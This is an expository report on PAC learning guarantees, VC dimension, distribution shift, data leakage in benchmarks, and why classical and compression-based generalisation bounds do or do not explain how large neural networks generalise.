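# PAC learning guarantees and generalisation beyond the training distribution: do neural networks and reinforcement learning overfit?

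## Samples, distributions and the two sides of the dispute

Machine learning builds computer programs whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. Such a program is useful only if it can handle cases that were not among its examples, an ability researchers call generalisation. Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when generalisation can be guaranteed. Its best-known results, including the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, apply only to new cases that come from the same source as the examples. When a trained program fails on cases from elsewhere, researchers disagree about whether the method has failed or someone has used it outside the conditions that the guarantee covers.

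### A classifier of cats and dogs

Suppose a team wants a program that takes a photograph and answers "cat" or "dog". The team collects 10,000 photographs from a photo-sharing site and has a person label each one. These labelled photographs are the training sample. The site has its own mix of breeds, cameras, lighting and poses, so some kinds of picture are common and others are rare. A distribution describes such a mix mathematically by assigning a probability to every possible pair of a photograph x and a label y. Collecting a training example means drawing one pair at random according to those probabilities. No one knows the full distribution, so the team has only the sample to work from.

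A hypothesis is any fixed rule that gives a label to every possible photograph, including photographs that nobody has taken yet. Learning consists of choosing one hypothesis, h, out of many on the strength of the sample. Two numbers then describe how good the choice was:

- training error: the fraction of the n training photographs for which h(x) ≠ y;
- true error: the probability that h(x) ≠ y for a fresh pair (x, y) from the distribution.

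The team can compute the training error by counting mistakes on the training sample. They care about the true error, but they cannot calculate it without knowing the distribution. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two errors.

Training error can be far lower than true error. A program could store all 10,000 photographs with their labels, look up any picture it already holds, and answer "cat" to everything else. Its training error would be zero, but if half the site's pictures show dogs and pictures seldom repeat, its true error would be close to 50%. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, makes the same point with two students preparing for an exam. One memorises every answer from past papers; the other has a poor memory but picks up patterns and gets about 90% right. If the exam reuses old questions, the memoriser gets a perfect score.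 If the questions are new, the memoriser may be unable to answer them, while the other student can still expect about 90%.

This is why developers hold back a test set. The team sets aside, say, 2,000 further photographs, trains without them, and then counts the classifier's errors on them. The team cannot use the training photographs for this, because it chose the hypothesis for doing well on them. The test photographs played no part in that choice, so measuring the error on them is no harder in principle than estimating any other average from a random sample. If the classifier gets 100 of the 2,000 wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a standard error of about half a percentage point. The estimate is reliable only if the team does not use the test set to choose the hypothesis. A team that tries fifty versions and keeps whichever scores best on the test photographs has begun to fit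 those too. The usual remedy is to compare versions on a third batch, the validation set.

All of this assumes that training and test cases are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Textbooks call this assumption "i.i.d.", for "independent and identically distributed"; a plainer name is the same-distribution assumption. Dive into Deep Learning calls the assumption strong but says that without any such assumption "we would be dead in the water".

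### Neural networks and reinforcement learning

A neural network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The cat and dog classifier takes the brightness values of a photograph's pixels as input. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results on, until the last layer produces a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". Training usually starts from random weights. A program runs a small batch of labelled photographs through the network and computes a loss, which measures how bad the answers were. It then works out which way to move each weight to reduce the loss, moves each one slightly that way, and repeats this with the next batch, often for a very large number of steps. Every setting of the weights is a hypothesis, so training searches for a hypothesis with a low loss on the sample.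 Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* notes that large networks can fit even arbitrary labels on large datasets, so a low training error proves little about how well they generalise.

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns from rewards rather than from correct answers. The agent observes its situation in an environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to raise the total reward over time. For example, the agent might play a video game with the score as its reward. The policy is often a neural network. The agent's actions affect which situations it meets, and therefore what data it learns from. The "source" of cases is an environment, or a collection of environments such as the levels of a game, and a new case may be a level the agent never trained on.

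### Three questions that are easy to run together

We can test the finished cat and dog classifier on its training photographs, on other photographs from the same site, or on pictures from elsewhere, such as a veterinary clinic's X-rays, stills from a night-vision camera, or cartoons, which are the example in Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*. Training error measures performance on the training photographs, and a held-out test set gives a good estimate for other photographs from the site. Neither measures performance on pictures from elsewhere.

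*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) illustrates how complete this separation is. Suppose the top-left pixel is red in every training photograph. One hypothesis labels cats and dogs correctly whatever the pixel's colour, and another labels them correctly when the pixel is red but wrongly when it is yellow. The two hypotheses agree on every training photograph. If the source only ever produces photographs with a red corner pixel, they also get identical scores on any test set drawn from it, however large. Aaronson and colleagues say that nobody seriously expects a practical system to fail in this way, but they argue that the classical theorems do not explain why it doesn't.

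In an extreme change of source described in the textbook, the photographs stay the same but the labels all flip, so that what people called cats are now called dogs. No amount of training data from before the flip could reveal it. This is why *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2021) states that the problem of generalising to a new source is unsolvable without assumptions about the task. Real changes of source are usually milder. When cartoons replace photographs, the animals look different but "cat" still means the same thing, and people adapt without noticing.

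"Out-of-sample" literally means "not in the sample", so it could describe new data from the training distribution or from a different one. In teaching material on learning theory, it has the narrower meaning of new data from the training distribution. Gerchinovitz, in *Fondements théoriques du deep learning*, assumes that the classifier will face such data and gives "out-of-sample error" as another name for its risk on them. Kasy (2026), in *Foundations of machine learning*, likewise speaks of out-of-sample prediction errors when introducing PAC learning. Rohlfs (2022), in *Generalization in Neural Networks*, also defines out-of-sample cases as coming from the same population as the training data, and calls cases from new populations "out-of-distribution". But Rohlfs notes that authors use some of these terms in differing and overlapping ways, and that the field has no universally accepted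 lexicon. The blog post *Expressivity, Trainability, and Generalization in Machine Learning* (2017) calls generalisation "weak" when the distribution is the same and "strong" when it is different.

So two people can agree that a network "generalises out of sample" when one means that it scores well on held-out photographs from the site and the other means that it succeeds on whatever inputs it receives next. This report uses "out-of-sample" for new cases from the same source as the training data and "out-of-distribution" for cases from a different source. The difference between the two sources is called a distribution shift.

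### When the test only looks new

Even testing a model on new cases from the same source is harder than it sounds. News is the standard example, because dozens of outlets publish much the same article when something important happens. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (2021) mentions a collection with more than 100 articles, from over 60 sources, about one trade accord between the United States, Canada and Mexico, all published within two days.

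If a developer randomly assigns 90% of the articles in such a collection to training and 10% to testing, and each event has ten near-identical articles, then a test article covers an event absent from training only when the other nine articles about it are also in the test set. The chance of that is 0.1 to the ninth power, or one in a billion. Practically every test article therefore repeats something in the training data, and a model that had only memorised the events could pass the test but perform very poorly on news about later events.

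Real collections are less extreme, but the effect is measurable. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) searched four text collections for near-duplicates. In RealNews, a collection of news articles, 14.4% of the held-out articles had a near-duplicate in the training set. RealNews had already been deduplicated by comparing the first 100 characters of each article, but this misses copies that begin with a different dateline. Lee and colleagues also examined a language model trained on another news collection. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, was 10.1 on held-out sentences with a near-duplicate in the training set and 23.6 on those without. Part of that difference could arise because repeated text is formulaic and easy to predict. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because models that Lee and colleagues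 trained on deduplicated web text did worse on the duplicated passages than a model trained on the original version.

Removing copies does not fully solve the problem, because journalists reword text. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied training items that match a test item in content but not in wording, which standard filters miss. Training on these items raised scores on held-out items from the same benchmark, but not on related benchmarks. Training on items that were similar but not equivalent to the test items brought no such gain.

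This also happens outside text datasets. In RVL-CDIP, a benchmark of scanned documents, 35.2% of the test images have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, according to *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026). The share ranges from 2% for file folders to 82% for specifications.

How much a leaky split inflates a model's score depends on what the model relies on. *Temporal Leakage in Financial News NLP* (2026) compares random splits with chronological ones, in which every test headline is later than the training headlines. For news of clinical studies, the random split gave a score about four times as high as the chronological split, and the score on a final, locked set of data was near zero. For news of mergers and acquisitions, the random split did not inflate the score. The 2021 work on unreliable news also found no clear decline in accuracy as the time gap between training and test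 articles grew, but splitting the data by news source lowered accuracy significantly.

The news example violates the independence assumption. The articles may all come from one pool, but they cluster by event, so an article in the test half is not effectively a separate draw. A developer can fix this by splitting the data by whole events or whole months instead of single articles. This requires deciding what counts as a new case. Splitting articles at random involves the same decision, but no one notices making it. The score from a random split fairly estimates how the model would do on one more article about the same events, which few users of a news model want to know.

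### The two sides

Hardly anyone in the dispute denies the theorems. Arjovsky gives each side a premise by saying both that generalising to arbitrary or unrelated data is futile and that, in most real problems, the available data is not quite the right kind.

One side holds that the learning method is not to blame when a model fails on data from a different source, because the guarantee assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. If a classifier trained on photographs does well on new photographs from the same site, it has learned what it could from its data. It has not overfitted, in the sense of fitting accidents of its sample that do not recur in the source. Its errors on cartoons show that someone used it for a task it was not trained for. No method can succeed on every conceivable source, so this side sees no reason to fault a particular method for failing on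 one. On this view, the people who collect the data and decide where to use the system should gather examples from the place of use or state what further assumptions they are making.

The other side argues that, in practice, the source of the data almost never stays the same, because cameras wear out, customers change their habits, and developers train a car in some cities and sell it in others. A guarantee that holds only for a fixed source therefore covers a situation that users rarely meet. On this view, a classifier that has fitted itself to the peculiarities of one website and fails elsewhere has overfitted in the sense that matters, just as the memorising program overfitted its 10,000 photographs, even if the classifier scores well on held-out photographs from the same site. People who hold this view ask for success only on the sources that a system can be expected to meet, not on every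 conceivable source. They consider a method that regularly falls short of that defective, whatever the theorems guarantee about its true error on the training distribution.

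## What a PAC guarantee promises

A team that chooses a rule for its low training error needs a reason to expect a low true error as well. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant supplied one in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). He described learning as acquiring a program without explicit programming, and asked which classes of rules a machine could provably learn from a feasible amount of data and computation.

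### The definition

In Valiant's original set-up, a learner tries to recognise a concept such as "elephant" from a list of true-or-false attributes. It sees examples of elephants drawn from a distribution D, in which some kinds can be more common than others. Valiant placed no restriction on D. A single number, h, sets both the accuracy and the confidence. With probability at least 1 − 1/h, the algorithm must produce a rule that never accepts a non-elephant and misses at most a fraction 1/h of the elephants drawn from D. Its running time may grow only polynomially with h and the size of the problem. Valiant remarked that two separate numbers would be more precise, and later authors use two.

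*VC Theory Overview* (Skalse, 2023) gives the now-standard definition. The hypothesis class H is the set of all rules that the learning method could output, and we assume for now that one of them labels every case correctly. H is PAC learnable if there are a method and a sample size m(ε, δ) such that, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, every distribution D, and every choice of the correct rule within H, at least m(ε, δ) independent draws from D are enough for the method to output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule whose true error on D is at most ε.

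The ε is the "approximately" in the name and the δ is the "probably". Kearns, Li and colleagues, in *Recent Results on Boolean Concept Learning*, show why a learner needs both allowances, using the task of telling lions from other animals. Midget lions may exist but be so rare that none appears in the sample. The learned rule will then wrongly require lions to be large, but it will make few errors because midget lions are rare. These errors count towards ε. By very bad luck, every lion in the sample could also be one that can walk on two legs, and the learned rule might then reject most lions. No method can rule out such a sample, so δ limits the probability of drawing one.

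The user chooses ε and δ, which together with the class H determine the sample size. This size is fixed before the distribution D and must work for every D. If it could depend on D, the guarantee would be much less useful, because a team that did not know D could not tell when it had collected enough data.

"Probably" describes the procedure before anyone draws a sample. Sterkenburg (2024) warns in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* that this is easy to misread. If δ is 0.01, at least 99% of possible samples, weighted by their probability, lead to a good rule. Strictly, the team can conclude only that a reliable procedure produced the particular rule it got from its own sample.

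### The bound for a finite class

When H contains finitely many rules, a short argument gives a sufficient sample size. Suppose the learner outputs any rule with zero training error on m examples. We call a rule bad if its true error exceeds ε.

1. A given bad rule labels a random case correctly with probability less than 1 − ε. Since the draws are independent, it labels all m examples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^m.
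2. The learner can output a bad rule only if at least one bad rule survives all m examples. The probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities, a fact called the union bound. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any survives is at most |H|(1 − ε)^m.
3. Because 1 − ε is never more than e^(−ε), this probability is at most |H|e^(−εm).
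4. Requiring |H|e^(−εm) ≤ δ and solving for m gives m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

Suppose 20 binary digits are enough to specify any rule in the class, so there are 2^20 rules, a little over a million. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives (13.86 + 4.61)/0.05, or about 370 examples. Doubling the number of rules adds only 14 examples, and dividing δ by 100 adds 92. Halving ε, by contrast, doubles the sample.

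The argument relies on the same-distribution assumption from the first step. Independence allows the probabilities to be multiplied, and a fixed D gives the bad rule the same chance of being exposed at every draw. The definition of "bad" also depends on D, so no number of examples from D will eliminate a rule that fails only on inputs that D never produces, like the one that mislabels photographs with a yellow corner pixel.

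The bound depends on the number of rules in the class, not on their length. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (Shalizi, 2010) illustrates this with a deliberately absurd class. It lists all possible rules in order and keeps only those whose serial number is p^(p^p) for some prime p no larger than the number of examples. Most of these rules are extremely long programs, but there are few of them, so the bound is as good as it would be for the same number of short ones.

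### Infinite classes and VC dimension

If a rule has even one continuously adjustable weight, its class is infinite, and so is ln|H|. But rules that differ slightly in their weights usually label a given sample identically, so the guarantee can depend instead on how many different labellings the class can produce. The mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis worked out the consequences in the late 1960s and early 1970s.

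A class of rules shatters a set of points if, for every way of assigning two labels to the points, some rule in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. Tang (2026), in *Machine Learning*, gives the example of straight lines that divide a plane into a "yes" side and a "no" side. Three points at the corners of a triangle have eight labellings, and a line can produce each of them. Lines cannot shatter any set of four points. If the points form a square, for instance, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore 3, and for linear rules with p inputs it is p + 1.

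VC dimension often rises with the number of adjustable weights, but it is a different quantity. Sterkenburg mentions the sine curves sin(αx), which have one parameter, α, and an infinite VC dimension. A curve that oscillates fast enough can fit any labelling of suitably placed points. A finite class has VC dimension at most log₂|H|, so the million rules in the worked example have a VC dimension of at most 20.

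An infinite VC dimension makes PAC learning impossible. Suppose that H shatters 2m points and the learner has seen the labels of m of them. Whatever it predicts for the rest, some rule in H agrees with all the labels seen so far and contradicts every prediction. If H has infinite VC dimension, such a set of points exists for every sample size m. If the VC dimension is a finite number d, the number of labellings that H can produce eventually grows far more slowly than the number of possible labellings, and a more elaborate version of the union-bound argument works. Skalse reports that a sample size proportional to (d/ε)log(1/ε) + (1/ε)log(1/δ) is then enough for any method that fits its training data perfectly. For every method, there is some distribution and some correct rule for which it needs at least (d − 1)/(32ε) examples.

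Blumer and colleagues connected this work with Valiant's definition in the 1980s. The result is that a class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite, and in that case choosing a rule with the lowest training error is enough to learn it. Sterkenburg calls this the fundamental theorem of statistical learning theory.

### When no rule in the class is perfect

The assumption that H contains a perfect rule is usually false. People mislabel photographs, and some photographs are too blurred for any rule to get right. The agnostic version of PAC learning drops this assumption and makes D a distribution over photographs and labels together. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must return a rule whose true error is no more than ε above the lowest true error of any rule in H.

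The proof requires the sample to be representative for every rule at once, meaning that each rule's training error lies within ε/2 of its true error. The rule with the lowest training error then has a true error at most ε/2 above that training error. Its training error is no higher than that of the best rule, which is at most ε/2 above the best rule's true error. The chosen rule's true error is therefore at most ε above the best rule's. In a review of a learning-theory textbook, Shalizi gives (2/ε²)ln(2|H|/δ) as a sufficient sample size for a finite class. For the same million rules, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is about 15,300 examples instead of 370.

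The increase comes from squaring ε. One mistake is enough to eliminate a rival when a perfect rule exists, but when the best rule errs 30% of the time, the learner has to estimate error rates precisely enough to distinguish it from rules that err 35% of the time. Finite VC dimension remains the exact condition for learnability, with a sample size proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε².

A poor classifier can satisfy an agnostic guarantee. If the best rule in H has a true error of 30%, a rule with 35% error satisfies the guarantee for ε = 0.05. Enlarging H may add a better rule, but the learner then needs more examples to find it.

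These bounds also tend to be loose, because they must hold even for the worst possible distribution. Tang gives a bound on how far true error can exceed training error for every rule in a class. When the rules are lines in the plane, the bound is about 30 percentage points with 10,000 examples and 95% confidence. For large neural networks, bounds of this type usually exceed 100%, which makes them vacuous.

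### The held-out test

A team with a finished classifier can get a much tighter guarantee from a test set. This guarantee uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. If the team fixes a single classifier before drawing the n test cases, the probability that its test error and true error differ by more than t is at most 2e^(−2nt²).

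With n = 10,000, setting this probability to 5% gives t = 0.0136. If the cat and dog classifier gets 5% of 10,000 fresh photographs wrong, the team can say with 95% confidence that its true error is between about 3.6% and 6.4%. This range is cautious because Hoeffding's inequality holds whatever the true error is. The ordinary standard-error calculation gives a margin of about 0.4 percentage points for an error rate near 5%.

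The formula does not include the size of H or its VC dimension, so the same margin applies to a straight line and to a network with a billion weights. If the team instead prepares fifty versions in advance and keeps the one with the best test score, the union bound over all fifty widens the margin from 1.4 to about 1.9 points. That calculation no longer applies once the team redesigns versions in response to their test scores.

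A PAC bound gives a reason, before training, to expect that a certain amount of data will produce a good rule. A held-out test can't do this, because it can only measure a rule that already exists. But the test is usually the better tool for someone who only wants to know how well a trained network does on the distribution it was trained on.

### What "distribution-free" leaves fixed

Learning theorists call PAC guarantees distribution-free because the sufficient sample size does not depend on D. The team does not have to assume that brightness values follow a bell curve, or that one attribute is independent of another. In an example from Kearns and colleagues, few lions can walk on two legs, but almost all circus lions can. The guarantee holds even if attributes depend on each other in ways this complicated or more so.

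D must stay the same, however, because the definition uses it both to draw the examples and to measure the error. Kearns and colleagues assume nothing about D "except that it is time-invariant". They note that having claws might be enough to distinguish lions from the other animals in a circus. A learner trained only on circus animals could therefore output "has claws" and satisfy its guarantee, although the rule would not distinguish lions from wild cats or bears.

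A classifier with a small true error can also fail on every case of a particular kind. Suppose that 3% of the site's photographs were taken at night, and that the classifier gets all of these wrong and all others right. Its true error is 3%, which is below ε = 0.05. If someone then uses it with a night-vision camera that produces similar pictures, it will be wrong every time. This does not contradict the theorem, which limits the error only when cases arrive in their original proportions.

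Valiant accepted this from the start. The 1984 paper requires the learner's rule to agree with the teacher's on nearly all natural inputs and treats behaviour on unnatural inputs as irrelevant. Valiant suggested that thought experiments about unnatural situations may be meaningless for this reason. In *Probably Approximately Correct*, Valiant (2013) put the assumption in terms of time, writing that induction is not logically fail-safe and that if the world suddenly changes, "one should not expect or require good generalization into the future". Valiant also recommends caution in carrying expertise from one environment to another, and learning again from the new one. The book's example is Kofi Annan, later UN Secretary-General, who came to Minnesota from Africa as a student and thought the locals' ear muffs ridiculous until he walked around the campus on a cold day.

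The statistician Glenn Shafer asked how often the world stays stable enough for such a guarantee to apply. He was writing in a 2009 symposium (*Abstracta*, *Special Issue III*) on *Reliable Reasoning*, a book about learning theory by the philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni. Shafer traced the dispute to 1703, when Jacob Bernoulli told Leibniz that records of past deaths could reveal the probability that a young person will outlive an old one. Leibniz replied that new diseases might appear, and that no number of observed deaths limits what may happen next. Shafer added that statistical tests generally show that the order of the cases matters in the data sets used to compare learning methods, so researchers routinely shuffle the cases first. Shuffling makes the training and test portions alike, but future cases may still differ from both.

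Harman and Kulkarni answered that the assumption fits some useful tasks, such as reading handwritten postal codes, and that the basic theory works well enough when conditions change slowly. This is a reasonable defence of the theory within its range, but it gives no way to tell how slow the change must be. According to Shafer, some methods succeed anyway because the relation between inputs and labels often stays stable while the mix of inputs changes. PAC learning does not include this assumption about the task.

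### What the theory justifies about induction

The problem of induction is to justify drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. Harman and Kulkarni regard learning theory as one kind of answer. It shows what can be proved, without knowing D, about how reliably a method will classify new cases. They do not offer it as a complete theory of scientific reasoning. The philosopher Michael Strevens observed in the Abstracta symposium that anyone who assumes a stable regularity already assumes a certain uniformity in nature. Even with that assumption, countless rules fit any finite sample and disagree about the next case, and PAC theorems address this problem.

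Strevens also complained that such theories justify methods but leave beliefs unsupported. A traveller about to board an aircraft wants good reason to trust current aerodynamics, but these theories promise only that the method behind it will eventually reach the truth. The complaint applies more to theories of long-run convergence than to PAC bounds, which come with a definite sample size. But the confidence level in a PAC bound is a property of the procedure, so part of the complaint stands. Harman and Kulkarni replied that if a method is reliable, the data and the features of a new case provide evidence for the classification it recommends.

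Sterkenburg holds that the justification is always relative to a hypothesis class. A "no free lunch" theorem shows why it cannot be absolute. In Tang's version, there are 2m possible inputs and the learner receives m examples. For every learning method, there is a distribution on which some rule is perfectly correct, but the method has at least a one-in-ten chance of an error of 10% or more. The method can fail even though the training and test data come from the same source, because nothing restricts what the correct rule might be. A learner therefore needs an inductive bias, a preference among rules that fit the data equally well, and the theorems cannot show that the bias suits the problem.

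This weakens a popular argument for Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. Learning theory does not show that a simple rule is more likely to be true than a complicated one with the same training error. As Shalizi's class of enormous programs illustrates, a small class of complicated rules has the same guarantee as an equally small class of simple ones. Sterkenburg defends a more limited argument, in which simplicity is a property of the whole class, measured by its VC dimension. A PAC guarantee requires a class of finite VC dimension, and a lower dimension gives a stronger guarantee from the same data. That is a reason to express prior knowledge in as simple a class as the knowledge permits. An even simpler class might exclude every good rule, and the learner would then be guaranteed only the best of the bad rules that remain.

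Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, see a practical benefit in preferring short rules, but no evidence that short rules are more likely to be true. A learner that does not know how rich a class it needs can start with the shortest rules and admit longer ones until the class includes the correct rule. Ordering rules by length gives this search a natural starting point and keeps the early classes small. Sterkenburg, by contrast, claims an epistemic justification because a simpler class helps the learner avoid error, but only if the learner already has reason to believe that the class contains a good rule.

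## Whether the guarantees reach neural networks in use

PAC bounds hold for neural networks as they do for any other class of rules, but for large networks the classical bounds are nearly always vacuous. People who excuse a large network's failures on unfamiliar data by saying that its guarantee covered only the training distribution are therefore assuming a guarantee that these bounds rarely provide.

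### What the classical bounds require

A network with one million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so its class is finite and the finite-class bound applies. The natural logarithm of that number is about 22 million, and dividing it by ε = 0.05 gives a sufficient sample of about 440 million examples. This optimistic version assumes that some setting of the weights labels every case correctly. The agnostic version, which drops that assumption, gives nearly 18 billion. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 50,000 training images. For a sample of that size, the optimistic formula gives an error bound of about 44,000%, which is uninformative because error cannot exceed 100%.

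The formula gives a sufficient number of examples, but teams can succeed with fewer, and in practice they do. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a small version of the image-recognition network Inception, with about 1.65 million weights, on CIFAR-10. It correctly classified every training image and 89% of the test images.

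One possible explanation was that counting weights overstates the size of the class. Training might reach only a small, simple part of the class, and a better measure of that part would then give a useful bound. The blogger LawrenceC, who entered the field as an undergraduate in early 2016, recalls in *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026) that researchers were cautiously optimistic about finding such a measure.

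### Networks that memorise random labels

Zhang and colleagues replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a class chosen at random and left the images, network and training settings unchanged. The labels then had no relation to the images, so there was no pattern to learn. The small Inception network still reached 100% accuracy on the training images but scored 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing achieves with ten classes. Every other network they tried on CIFAR-10 fitted more than 99% of the random labels. Networks also fitted their training data when the researchers scrambled the pixels of each image or replaced the images with random noise. Training on random labels took longer than training on true ones, but only by a small factor.

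ImageNet is a much larger collection, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A full-sized Inception network trained on random labels learned 95.2% of them and classified 0.11% of the test images correctly, where guessing would get 0.1%. With the true labels and the same settings, it classified 59.8% correctly.

Some bounds on the generalisation gap depend only on the hypothesis class, the training algorithm and the number of examples. All three were the same for random and true labels in these experiments, so any such bound must also be the same, and it cannot be used to tell a network that has learned something from one that has only memorised. With random labels, the small Inception network had a gap of about 90 percentage points, so a valid bound of this type must be at least that high. With true labels and the same settings, the gap was about 14 points.

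VC dimension has this problem because it depends only on the class. Rademacher complexity, another standard measure, has it too, because it is defined by how well a class can fit random labels. Uniform stability measures how much replacing one training example can change an algorithm's output. It is a property of the algorithm alone, so it does not depend on whether the labels make sense. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples, where d is the number of input values per example. For the CIFAR-10 images, which they cropped to 28 by 28 pixels, about 102,000 weights are enough.

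Another possible explanation for generalisation was regularisation, a set of techniques that discourage overly complicated fits. Weight decay penalises large weights, and data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images. Removing both lowered the small Inception network's test accuracy only from 89% to just under 86%. On ImageNet, a network with weight decay and dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, still fitted 91% of the random labels. One CIFAR-10 network failed to fit random labels when trained with weight decay, so the techniques have some effect, but they cannot be the main reason that networks generalise.

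*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) uses the result to argue that the effective class is not simple. If it were, training error and true error would be close. Random labels force the true error to be high, so the training error would also be high, but it was close to zero. Yet the same networks generalise well when trained on true labels.

### Bounds that grow as the error falls

Theorists responded with bounds that depend on the trained network as well as its class. Several use the sizes of the weights. Roughly, such a bound is the product of the most each layer can amplify its input and the distance the weights have moved from their random starting values, divided by the margin and by the square root of the number of examples, m. The margin is the correct class's score minus the runner-up's. A network that fits its data by a wide margin without large changes to its weights would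 have a small bound.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested how these bounds change with more data. They trained five-layer networks on different numbers (m) of handwritten digits from MNIST, and stopped each run once the network classified 99% of its training examples by a margin of at least 10. Test error fell in proportion to m^−0.43, so ten times as much data reduced it to about 37% of its value. The bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68, so ten times as much data made them at least 4.7 times as large. With more data, the weights moved further from their starting values and the layers amplified more, which outweighed the division by √m. These networks updated their weights after every example, and the bounds behaved better when training used larger batches.

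Nagarajan and Kolter attributed the problem to uniform convergence, the proof method behind nearly all these bounds. As in the agnostic PAC argument, it limits the difference between training error and true error, in both directions, for every rule at once. A theorist can tighten the bound by leaving out rules that training would never produce. Nagarajan and Kolter considered the tightest version possible, which keeps only the rules that the algorithm actually outputs, and constructed examples in which the bound is still useless.

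In the simplest example, each input has a short part that reveals the label and a very long part that is pure noise. One step of training produces a linear rule whose weights include the sum of the training examples' noise, with signs that depend on their labels. The arithmetic then works as follows:

- On a fresh input, the short part adds about 4 to the score in the correct direction. The new noise is unrelated to the stored noise and adds almost nothing, so the rule is right.
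- On a training input, the noise matches part of the stored noise and adds about 32 more, so the rule is right by a wide margin.
- If someone reverses the noise in a training input and keeps its label, the score becomes about 4 − 32 = −28, and the rule is wrong.

The rule therefore has a true error close to zero but misclassifies every example in the reversed training sample. Reversed noise is as probable as the original noise, so the reversed sample is just as likely to be drawn as the original. A uniform bound may exclude a fraction δ of all possible samples, but it must exclude the same samples for every rule. It therefore cannot exclude every rule's bad sample, and must be large enough to cover the gap between a true error near zero and a training error of 100%. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that every two-sided uniform bound is nearly vacuous in this example, even if it covers only rules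 with a true error close to zero.

Nagarajan and Kolter also found this effect in a neural network with two layers and 100,000 hidden units. The network had to tell whether a point in 1,000 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.1. Its test error fell as the number of training examples rose from about 4,000 to 65,000. The researchers then moved every training point to the nearest place on the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all the moved points, although they had the same distribution as the originals. Its boundary between the spheres bulged around each original training point, far enough to put the moved point on the wrong side. New points seldom fall in these bulges, so the bulges hardly affect the true error.

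Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that large networks in general learn boundaries that are simple overall but have many tiny irregularities. Their proof does not establish this, because it covers only constructed examples. It also leaves open whether explicit regularisation would make the method work, and it does not apply to a truly one-sided bound. They showed that the PAC-Bayes bounds then available also fail in the constructed examples.

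### A bound based on compression

PAC-Bayes and compression bounds have nevertheless given useful numbers for some real networks. They replace the size of the class with a preference among its rules, which the analyst must fix before seeing the data. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a simple version. Every rule h in the class receives a prior weight P(h), and the weights add up to no more than 1. With probability at least 1 − δ over a sample of n examples, every rule then satisfies

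true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)].

The term ln(1/P(h)) is a penalty that is small for a rule with high prior probability and large for one with low prior probability. The term ln(1/δ) grows as the required confidence, 1 − δ, rises, but it is only about 3 for δ = 0.05. Dividing by 2n makes the margin shrink as the sample grows.

The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to each rule h, allowing it a failure probability of δP(h), and combines the results with a union bound. These probabilities add up to at most δ. A rule with a larger P(h) has a larger allowed failure probability, so its margin can be narrower. If all the rules have equal weight, the penalty is ln|H| and the result is again a bound of the classical type.

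To apply the formula to a network, an analyst can favour rules with short descriptions. After training, the analyst compresses the network into a file of C bits with a method chosen in advance, which makes the penalty at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a file of 32 million bits, the uncompressed size of the million-weight network, gives a useless margin of about 1,490 percentage points, while a file of 8,000 bits gives 24 points.

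The same formula separates learning from memorising. If a network fits 50,000 random labels from ten classes, running it on the images recovers the labels, so its file must contain at least as much information as they do, about 166,000 bits. That makes the margin larger than 100 points and the bound vacuous, as it should be for random labels. A network that has learned a real pattern may fit into a much smaller file, which would make the margin smaller.

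A full PAC-Bayes bound applies to a probability distribution Q over rules rather than to a single rule. The penalty becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and the prior, a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. If many similar settings of the weights work equally well, Q can spread across all of them. The penalty is then smaller because Q doesn't have to specify the weights exactly.

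Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this approach in 2017 to obtain a non-vacuous bound for a network with many more weights than training examples. The bound was for a stochastic network, whose weights are drawn at random from Q. According to Wilson, their bounds were informative for MNIST with its real labels but vacuous for a noisy version. In 2022, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues proved, with at least 95% confidence, that a network with millions of weights had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

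Lotfi's group extended the method to large language models in 2024, which meant handling a loss with no upper limit and tokens (words or pieces of words) that depend on each other. In 2025, Marc Finzi and colleagues published bounds that improve as language models grow. Wilson reports that the bounds match the known relationship between a model's size, its training data and its loss.

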